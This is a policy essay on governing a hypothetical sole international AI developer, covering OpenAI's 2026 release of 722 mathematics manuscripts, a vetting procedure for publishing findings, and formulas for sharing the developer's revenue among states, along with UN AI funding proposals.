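The 1946 Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and resumed close cooperation with the United States only in 1958. A state that sent its best scientists to the sole developer and was then denied the results might also start its own programme.

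### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest science to publish because few theorems are dangerous, but OpenAI still had problems with publishing it in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September it announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations describing fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification.

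Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of their research spread, and of copying the unusual approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Outsiders would probably need to see OpenAI's internal records to judge who is right.

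The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a declaration in which they argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to explain new methods or cite earlier work. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Scientific American had already reported in August that the key step in an earlier OpenAI result combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, and that the company's first press release seemed to overlook prior work.

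OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and set out rules for releasing the results the companies already had. A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The details below come mainly from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, and from Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

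| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, kept earlier versions public and said it was exploring community hosts |
| The prompts, time, estimated cost and summarised reasoning for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing and ten summaries of reasoning, but no prompts or times for individual problems |
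| Formal proofs where possible, and a clear statement of each paper's status | Supplied formal proofs for many of the results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Said it had given the model about 4,000 problems |
| Money for mathematicians to study the results, distributed by existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

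The formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A person must still confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the paper claims to prove. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November, and human readers had to check the rest.

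OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

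Nobody outside OpenAI could check how its model had produced the results. The company said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model to repeat the work. Some mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself. A sole developer's claims would be even harder to test, because the ban would stop any other laboratory from building a comparable model.

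Mathematicians were divided over OpenAI's release. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power and urged colleagues to stop working with the company, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought it marked the start of a new era. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind had already answered the Fields medallists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He pointed out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and that many people may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof. He may well be right, but OpenAI published faster than mathematicians could read, and its list of abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages.

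### A public laboratory for AI-assisted science

In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Every researcher would get free basic access, and those with larger projects would apply for more computing power. He suggests the European Union and Canada are well placed to build it because both are already spending heavily on public AI computing. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years, and the EU is offering up to €10 billion in public funding for large AI data centres.

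Koukoulopoulos has four objections to leaving frontier AI with private companies. First, researchers may need to use confidential data. Second, their prompts contain unpublished ideas that a system might later reproduce. Third, companies gain more from speed than from careful explanation. Fourth, only people the companies choose can use the strongest models. He gives the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record on the gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days.

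An international developer could meet some of these objections by reserving computing time for academics. But as the only frontier laboratory, it would not provide the independent alternative that Koukoulopoulos most wants. A mathematician who suspected it of using her unpublished ideas, as Buckmaster suspected OpenAI, would have no comparable model to switch to. The developer would need to prevent its own scientists from seeing researchers' prompts and let an outside auditor inspect the logs.

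### Secrecy and openness compared

A closed laboratory is likely to miss more errors, though the mathematics episode is ambiguous evidence for this. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, which would favour publication. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own internal audit. If the audit did find the error, a closed laboratory might have caught it too, although OpenAI did so only after publishing the papers. MAGIC's compartments would make such checking harder, since few people could follow an argument from one group's work into another's.

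Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from knowing whether the models were safe. Independent testers can find weaknesses that others miss, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The developer could admit such testers without publishing what they saw, but member governments would then have to trust the testers.

Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit scientists, who build their careers on published work. Someone who left MAGIC after ten years would have little to show an employer and could not lawfully work on similar projects. The only employer willing to pay for her knowledge might be a government running a hidden programme. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, but a network would be harder to secure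 than a single site.

The main danger of openness is that published methods could make the ban unenforceable. If the developer published a method that cut the computation needed for training by nine tenths, a company that stayed just under Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP could legally train a model that used to require almost 10^28. To restore the old limit, members would have to lower the threshold to 10^26, which would bar some companies from training models they were already building.

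When the developer is unsure whether to publish a finding, it should wait, because it can publish later but cannot undo publication. Waiting achieves less when outsiders are likely to make the same discovery soon. For example, there is little reason to keep a method secret for a decade if outsiders will probably find it within a year.

### A release procedure

A sole developer might vet its findings in the following steps.

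1. Scientists from outside the team check the finding, search the literature for earlier work and have a model write a readable account. If the finding is a proof, they also try to formalise it.
2. A hazard panel estimates what harm someone could do with the finding, how much computing power they would need, and how soon others are likely to discover it. Its members come from several states, and the host state has no veto.
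3. The panel can delay release until a fixed date. When the date arrives the developer publishes the finding, unless two thirds of the panel vote for another delay.
4. The panel can remove dangerous details. The published version states that something is missing.
5. Vetted scientists from member states see the finding, first in secure reading rooms if the panel thinks it sensitive.
6. The developer releases it to everyone through an independent repository, along with the prompts, the computing cost and a list of similar problems on which the model failed.
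7. Authors, members and outside scientists can appeal to a separate board, either to release a finding or to stop a release. A public register gives the number of withheld findings in each field and their review dates, since nobody can appeal against a decision they don't know about.

AGMAI shows why the panel's decisions would have to be binding. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group's nine members are independent of the companies and that only confidentiality limits what they say in public. But they have no power to make decisions, and OpenAI said from the start that they would not advise it on how fast to proceed.

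A proof about fluid equations would pass the hazard panel in a day, so the internal review would matter most. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean. The sole developer could do the same, then release the rest in batches small enough for specialists to read. A fast way to factor large numbers would need more care, because it would break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. The panel would have to delay publishing it while banks and governments changed their software, and ensure that no member's intelligence service used it in the meantime.

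A training shortcut would probably remain at the delay stage for years. Redaction would not help, because the method itself would be the main finding. Sharing it with members would give it to the states best able to use it if they left. Members could still benefit without seeing the method, because cheaper training would leave more money for lower prices or larger dividends. If outsiders published the same method, the panel would have little reason to keep the developer's version secret, though members might need to lower the compute threshold.

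Suppose the biological finding were a set of mutations that would let a bird flu virus spread easily between people. Health agencies would want the list to check farm samples for these mutations, and an attacker would want it too. In a similar case in December 2011, a US biosecurity board asked *Science* and *Nature* to cut key details from two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Officials struggled to find a way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the authors revised their papers, and both journals printed the mutations.

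A sole developer could set up a secure channel to public health laboratories before it needed one. It would publish the fact that dangerous mutations exist and send the list to the laboratories, perhaps as a test kit that detects the mutations without revealing the whole set. If the panel left out a country with bird flu on its farms, that country's government could appeal. The appeal board would need the power to decide within days, because the virus might already be spreading.

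## Dividing the revenue among states

The member states of a sole developer would have to choose between lower prices and larger dividends before dividing any revenue, regardless of what the developer published or kept secret.

### Cheaper access or larger dividends

Suppose that the number of units of access that users buy, Q, falls by one each time the price, P, rises by one:

Q = 100 − P

Suppose also that running the model costs nothing. At a price of 50, the developer sells 50 units and makes its largest possible profit, 2,500. Buyers who would have paid more than 50 save 1,250 in total. At a price of zero, users take 100 units and gain 5,000, but there is no dividend. Free access leaves the world 1,250 better off, because people who value the model at less than 50 can use it.

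A modest price preserves most of the dividend. Cutting the price from 50 to 20 lowers the owners' profit by 900, to 1,600, and raises users' gain by 1,950, to 3,200. In practice, the price would also have to cover chips and electricity, and someone would have to pay for training.

A member's preferred price depends on its share of the profit, s, and its share of the use, u. Its total gain is:

s × P × (100 − P) + u × (100 − P)² ÷ 2

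A state with a larger share of the use than of the profit does best when access is free. For any other state, the best price is 100 × (s − u) ÷ (2s − u), where s is its share of the profit and u is its share of the use. Forethought's draft treaty gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity, and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) puts the American share of world output at about 26 per cent. If use follows output, the United States would want a price of 33. Compared with free access, that price would raise its gain from 1,300 to 1,733 and reduce everyone else's from 3,700 to 2,711. Under the draft's voting rules, the United States could impose that price alone.

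Its closest partners, the other eight founders, would object. They produce roughly 18 per cent of world output but would hold only 15 per cent of the equity, so on these assumptions they would want free access too. Intelsat reduced this conflict by tying each member's investment to its use of the satellites. When a member's share of the profit equals its share of the use, it gets back as profit the extra it pays under a high price, so every member prefers the price that is best for all of them together.

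### Forethought's formula

The draft treaty of Forethought divides the equity into four blocks. On a profit of $100 billion, they would receive the following amounts.

| Block | Share of equity | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent | $52 billion |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent | $15 billion |
| Equity for sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23 per cent | $23 billion |
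| All states in good standing | 10 per cent | $10 billion |

Half of the last block goes to countries equally and half by population. If 190 states with 8.2 billion people qualify, each country receives:

$5 billion ÷ 190 + $5 billion × (its population ÷ 8.2 billion)

That is about $26 million per state plus 61 cents per person. A country of 130 million people, about the size of Ethiopia, would get roughly $105 million, or 81 cents per person. This is about a quarter of Ethiopia's daily output per person, going by the income figures GovAI used to compare prices. A country of 10,000 people would also get about $26 million, or over $2,600 per person.

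Members receive whatever compliant outsiders receive, so the founders would also get a share of this reserve. The United States would get about $230 million more.

The $52 billion looks less generous once the cost of the equity is included. Founders invest in proportion to their holdings and the reserved 10 per cent is apparently free, so investors pay for all of the equity but own 90 per cent of it. Forethought thinks that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project needed that much capital, the United States would invest about $578 billion and earn 9 per cent a year on it, compared with 10 per cent without the reserve. The reserve therefore works like a 10 per cent tax on investors' returns, which is a modest amount to give up to get other countries to accept the ban.

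The largest share available to an outsider is the 23 per cent for sale, and the draft does not limit how much one buyer may take. A state that bought the whole block would receive $23 billion and become the second-largest owner, with a larger stake than all the other founders combined. But the developer would sell this equity in stages to finance successive training runs, and the draft does not specify who receives the profit on the unsold part.

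### Other ways to divide the same profit

International organisations have used or proposed several other rules for sharing costs and income among states. These rules would divide the same $100 billion very differently.

The simplest rule divides the profit among members in proportion to their use of the models. Intelsat's members shared their returns in roughly this way. Users of a sole developer's models would be more widely spread than Intelsat's were, so the United States would probably get a smaller share than it did from Intelsat. If use were proportional to the size of each economy, the shares would be close to those set by CERN's rule for contributions, which members pay in proportion to national income. CERN has no profit to distribute, but a treaty could use the same proportions for dividends.

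The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, has a more elaborate formula for its quotas. Quotas largely determine how much each member pays in and how many votes it has.

calculated quota = (0.5 × output + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures its trade and other current payments, and variability measures how much its foreign earnings and capital flows fluctuate. The power of 0.95 slightly reduces the shares of the biggest economies, and the IMF then rescales all the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, and China's is well below what the formula gives. A poor country that trades little and has few reserves gets a small share under this formula, which makes more sense for a lender than for a body distributing profits.

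Equal payment per person needs almost no formula. A profit of $100 billion comes to about $12.20 for everyone alive.

The most relevant attempt to write a formula for sharing a common resource comes from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor outside national waters. The law of the sea requires it to share the proceeds equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) describes tests of three formulas. The original one multiplies a country's share of population by an income weight, the average income per head of all members divided by the country's own. India would receive 27.72 per cent of the money under this formula, because it is both populous and fairly poor. The version that performed best in the tests takes the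 square root:

country's share = √(population share × income weight) ÷ the sum of the same quantity for all countries

India's share drops to 7.23 per cent, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with about a sixteenth of India's population, receives 3.50 per cent. The square root reduces differences in population, so this formula favours poor countries that are small or medium-sized. The Authority's table lists the Congo's share under the original formula as only 0.10 per cent, but that must be a misprint, since the calculation yields about 6.5 per cent. The Authority also tried doubling the strength of the income weight and found that more countries lost than gained.

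The following table applies these rules to four countries. The United States and Ethiopia do not belong to the Seabed Authority, so their figures in the Seabed Authority row are estimates from its formula. The IMF row uses actual quotas, and the Forethought row assumes that China, India and Ethiopia buy no equity.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's equity shares | $52.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
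| National income, or use if it follows income | $26 billion | $17 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| IMF quotas | $17.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Equal payment per person | $4.2 billion | $17 billion | $18 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Seabed formula with the square root | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |

The American share falls by a factor of almost 90 from the first row to the last. China does best when revenue is divided by national income or equally per person. These give it almost the same amount, so it might accept either. Ethiopia gets 30 times more under the seabed formula than under Forethought's. Very small states would prefer equal payments per state. Nauru would receive about $4 million of the $100 billion under the seabed formula, compared with $26 million from Forethought's reserve.

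But the rules that most favour poor countries give investors almost nothing, and a sole developer would need investors' capital. CERN and the IMF avoid this problem because their members do not expect a profit. The seabed rules avoid it because mining companies put up the capital and keep what remains after paying the Authority. A sole developer could combine the approaches by paying investors a fixed return first and dividing the rest by population or need. If investors put in $1 trillion and were promised 6 per cent, they would receive $60 billion, leaving $40 billion for everyone, four times Forethought's reserve.

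No one has yet received money under the seabed formulas. Greenpeace (2026) notes that the Authority has not approved any commercial mining contracts. A study that Greenpeace commissioned found that even with six mines working in the early 2030s, the payments would be extraordinarily small. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but the Authority also expects many countries' returns to be very small at first. Governments have been able to discuss the formulas calmly for years partly because there is no money to dispute.

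### The Windfall Clause

A fixed percentage would not rise if AI profits became far larger than any company has earned. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a rising share of extreme profits. The brackets work like income tax brackets but are set as fractions of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

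| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company donates | Bracket in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Over 10 per cent | 50 per cent | Over $12 trillion |

O'Keefe and his co-authors give an example set in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A company with $5 trillion in profit would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of the profit.

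Under the clause, a sole developer that earned $100 billion today would owe nothing. It would owe $10 billion, the amount in Forethought's reserve, only if its profit reached about $1.1 trillion. The clause yields more than Forethought's flat 10 per cent only when profits pass about $2.3 trillion. A charter could combine a flat 10 per cent on ordinary profits with higher rates above 1 per cent of world output. This would cost investors little unless they became extraordinarily rich.

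The clause appeals to companies because success on this scale is unlikely. With a 1 per cent chance of reaching $5 trillion and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the promise has an expected present cost of $649 million. If success were certain, the cost would be almost $65 billion. Members would create a sole developer because they expected AI to be enormously valuable, and it would have no competitors to take the profit away, so its investors would expect the promise to cost them a substantial sum.

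*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines profit as income before income taxes and gives 1 per cent of world output as an indicative threshold for windfall profits. It outlines several ways to distribute the money but leaves the choice open. The clause therefore determines how much the owners give away, but states would still need a formula like the Seabed Authority's to divide it.

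The profits could be taxed instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a tax mainly benefits the citizens of the state that collects it, whereas a donation can cross borders. Treaty members could agree on an international levy, which no single company or parliament could impose, and share the proceeds among states. A levy would still have the clause's other weakness, which is that companies can reduce their reported profit through accounting. A sole developer's contractors could also reduce its profit by overcharging it. Under Forethought's formula, each $10 billion of excessive fees would move $1 billion from the reserve to the contractors' shareholders.

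### Open Global Investment

Bostrom would rather let people and governments buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Under his Open Global Investment model, these are one or more ordinary corporations, open to investors worldwide. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the version with a single American company, the United States could favour it by restricting competitors or letting it buy them, which comes close to having a sole developer without a treaty organisation.

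He suggests several classes of share that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders or other key parties might get the shares with 1,000 votes. Capping each foreign country's holdings, at 20 per cent for example, would keep any one of them from dominating. A state could thus receive a large part of the income but have little control.

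Bostrom concedes that poor people cannot afford shares, but he compares his model with one in which the United States nationalises AI. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of shares worldwide has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Share ownership is therefore a little less unequal than American nationalisation, though both are extremely unequal. A treaty that paid everyone alive the same amount would have a coefficient of zero, but Bostrom doubts that governments would adopt anything so inclusive.

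He also suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, but this would be expensive. Suppose the company made $100 billion before tax, paid American corporation tax at 21 per cent and distributed the remaining $79 billion, and the stock market valued it at $2 trillion. Ethiopia would need to buy about $2.7 billion of shares to receive the $105 million a year that Forethought's formula would give it without any investment. It could sell the shares later, perhaps at a profit, but few poor countries could spare the money.

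Governments that can afford shares might buy them as insurance. GovAI describes a proposal for a public body to buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends to people in many countries. Its holdings would gain value when AI companies did well, which is probably also when AI would disrupt the most jobs. A country's own tax revenue might fall at the same time.

Shares in the developer would be easier to arrange than a new treaty formula because property law already protects them. That protection would still depend partly on the host government's promise not to impose special taxes, and shareholders in other countries would have no direct say if it broke that promise.

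### Governments or citizens

GovAI thinks that states may value money more than goods worth the same amount, such as access to a model or a shipment of vaccines, because they can spend money on whatever they decide they need. It leaves open who within a country should receive the money.

Paying governments is cheap and respects their right to set their own budgets, but a corrupt government could keep the money. Paying citizens directly avoids that risk but requires a reliable list of citizens and a way to reach them. Some people would have no identity papers, and refugees might appear on two countries' lists or on none. Direct payment would also mean outsiders deciding how to distribute resources inside another country.

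The size of the payment matters as much as the principle. A transfer of 61 cents might cost more to make than it is worth, so it would be better to give the money to governments or pool it for purposes such as clinics and internet connections, as voluntary United Nations funds try to do. With a profit of $5 trillion, the population half of Forethought's reserve would pay about $30 a person. That is about $150 for a family of five, which would be worth sending if the family had a very low income.

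Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 per person. Politicians who want to spend the money on something else have to explain to voters why their cheques are smaller, so direct payments may be harder to cut than grants to a ministry. But Alaskans can vote out their government, whereas most recipients of a sole developer's dividends would live in countries with little influence over the developer.

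The charter could also split the payment, paying the equal per-state share to governments and the per-head share to citizens. Ethiopia's government would get $26 million and its population about $79 million. The developer could hold each person's small payments in an account until they were large enough to be useful, but a government that controls local banks could still find ways to take the money.

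### When there is no profit

A profit of $100 billion a year would be very large by current standards. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters had reported in August that Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion. A sole developer with the two companies' combined revenue of about $135 billion would have to keep its costs, including chips, electricity and staff, to about a quarter of that revenue to make $100 billion in profit. It might also earn less than today's companies do, because of competition from models below the compute threshold.

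The developer would probably make losses in its early years. If one training run cost $1 trillion, profits of $100 billion a year would take ten years to repay it, and the developer would want to train a better model long before then. Under Forethought's formula, states in good standing would receive nothing while the losses continued, but they would have to obey the ban from the first day.

Raising more money could also shrink their claim. If the developer issued as many new shares as already existed, a 10 per cent holding would become 5 per cent. Forethought's proposal postpones this problem by setting aside 23 per cent of the equity, which the developer can sell to new investors without reducing anyone else's share. Once it had sold that block, it would need to dilute existing owners, borrow, or ask members for more money. A charter could protect the reserve by requiring that it always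 hold 10 per cent, leaving investors to absorb the dilution.

Members of the Seabed Authority currently fund its budget through contributions based on the United Nations scale. Once mining revenue arrives, it will replace these contributions before anyone receives a dividend. A sole AI developer that worked this way would ask states to contribute before it shared any revenue. Rich members could probably accept that, but a poor country that had given up its freedom to train models would question whether joining was worthwhile if it then received a bill.

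Payments based on revenue would start sooner. The Authority expects to collect royalties from mining companies, and operators can owe royalties even in a year when they lose money. If a sole developer with $135 billion in revenue set aside 2 per cent, it would have $2.7 billion to distribute. Ethiopia would receive about $28 million if this were divided like Forethought's reserve. Contractors could not reduce the royalty by inflating their fees. However, the royalty would add to the price of access or to the developer's losses, so users and investors would pay for it.

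A fund could smooth the payments. The Authority has considered putting its net income into a Seabed Sustainability Fund instead of dividing it, so that it could spend the returns over many years and keep some wealth for later generations. If a sole developer saved $10 billion a year for ten years at 4 per cent interest, it would have about $120 billion and could then pay out $4.8 billion a year without spending the capital. The payments would continue through a bad year, though a political dispute could still interrupt them. But people who are poor now would be saving for people who will probably be richer. Governments at the Authority also disagreed about what the fund should pay for. Some wanted ocean research and others wanted broader goods such as action on climate change and infectious disease. An AI fund would have even more possible uses.

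### Taxes that disappear

A dividend can leave a government worse off if it replaces a larger amount of tax. Bostrom notes that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. If American companies made $100 billion in profit and paid the 21 per cent federal rate, the US Treasury would receive $21 billion without having invested anything. The Treasury would probably receive none of this if the sole developer were an international organisation, since these are usually exempt from national taxes.

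Forethought's formula would give the American government $52 billion instead, but the government would have to raise $578 billion in capital if the project cost $1 trillion. Borrowing that much at 4 per cent interest would cost about $23 billion a year. That would leave $29 billion, only $8 billion more than under the existing system. American shareholders would also lose profits, and the Treasury would lose whatever tax they paid on them.

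A smaller country with its own AI company could end up worse off. If a country of 68 million people taxed its leading AI company's annual profit of $4 billion at 25 per cent, and the ban halved that profit, the treasury would lose $500 million a year. Forethought's reserve would pay back about $68 million. The country would also lose income tax from engineers who moved to work for the developer, unless the developer opened a laboratory there.

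AI could also reduce tax revenue in countries that never had an AI company, if automation erodes their advantage in cheap labour. If a country had a million people in outsourced office jobs, each paying $1,000 a year in taxes, losing those jobs would cost its government $1 billion a year, almost ten times what Ethiopia would get from the reserve. Much of this loss might happen even without a sole developer, so members would argue over how much of it the developer should compensate.

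Under the seabed rules, the Authority must put some money into an Economic Assistance Fund before it shares any. The fund is for developing countries whose economies or export earnings are seriously harmed because seabed mining lowers the price or volume of the minerals they sell. A sole AI developer could likewise compensate states for lost industries before it paid dividends. But by 2022 the Authority had not settled what counts as serious harm, because the commission that is supposed to propose the criteria did not yet exist. Losses from an AI treaty would be harder to measure, because minerals have a market price, while nobody can observe what an AI company would have earned without the treaty's restrictions.

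Under a simpler rule, each AI company's government would receive the average annual tax the company paid in the three years before the ban. The payment would then fall by a tenth of the original amount each year until it reached zero, for a total of five and a half years' tax. A country that had been collecting $500 million a year would receive $2.75 billion. A company that was still losing money when the ban began would have paid almost no corporation tax, so its government would get almost nothing, even if the company had been about to become very profitable.

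## United Nations funds and access for developing countries

Under Forethought's formula, a poor country's dividend would depend on the sole developer making a large profit. The United Nations has a separate plan to help such countries with AI by collecting donations and spending them on computers, data and training. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants to raise $3 billion for it. In late November 2026 the plan was still a proposal.

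### A fund without pledges

In September 2024 an advisory body of outside experts published *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations). The report found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives set up outside the UN. It recommended a global fund for AI that would take public and private donations and "put a floor under the AI divide". GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* describes a companion proposal for a network of centres that would give researchers and social entrepreneurs expertise, training data and computing time.

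Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, that same month, but they did not create the fund. Instead, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options", which nobody would have to pay into.

Guterres answered in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to be spent over two to four years. His report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few AI specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some computers in universities or government offices and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries develop large models themselves.

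The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. It would pay for a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services, and for data sets, staff training and the skills to reuse existing models. It would not fund the training of frontier models.

Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that large technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. His precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health organisation. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, so a similar one would take more than 20 years to raise $3 billion. At the top rate of 0.05 per cent, the companies would have to handle $2 trillion of transactions a year to raise $1 billion.

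In February 2026 Guterres called for $3 billion, the top of his range. He told a summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026).

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments acted faster on the other parts of the 2024 report, probably because those parts cost less. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is a two-day meeting, and neither has money to distribute.

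The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries. People and organisations had sent over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The meeting ended with a general call for an inclusive system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The organisers had not intended to negotiate a treaty.

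Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that the fund would not exist before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Guterres had announced his $3 billion target five months earlier.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September, but the United States was wary of any larger role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

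At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres still described the fund as something he had proposed (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Apparently nobody had yet publicly pledged money to it. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for contributions.

The table shows what the UN's proposals amounted to by then.

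| Proposal | Sum proposed | Sum pledged | Who would pay | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $1 billion to $3 billion, then a target of $3 billion | None reported | Governments and foundations, perhaps companies and development banks | Basic computing power, data, training, use of existing models |
| Network of AI centres | No target reported | Mostly help in kind; 27 centres have joined | Universities, companies and governments | Expertise, courses, shared data |
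| Regional pools of AI chips, suggested in Barbados | No target reported | None reported | Governments, businesses and charities | A basic level of computing power for each country |

### Chinese and American programmes

China and the United States are also acting outside the UN. In September 2024 China published an action plan for AI capacity-building that promised developing countries ten training programmes by the end of 2025. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation is meant to build infrastructure and skills in poorer countries and operates separately from the UN's Dialogue.

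China's most useful contribution so far may be the free models its companies publish, since a ministry can download them without joining anything. But Asia Society notes reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on exporting its most advanced models.

The American approach is commercial. Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and software, sometimes financed with the help of US government loans or guarantees. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) cites experts who think Washington has weakened its offer by deciding case by case who may use advanced models, and has given too little attention to how China spreads its open models abroad.

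Neither country runs a fund that other governments could direct. A poor country can accept what one or both offer, and their rivalry gives it some bargaining power.

### What a country needs before a model is useful

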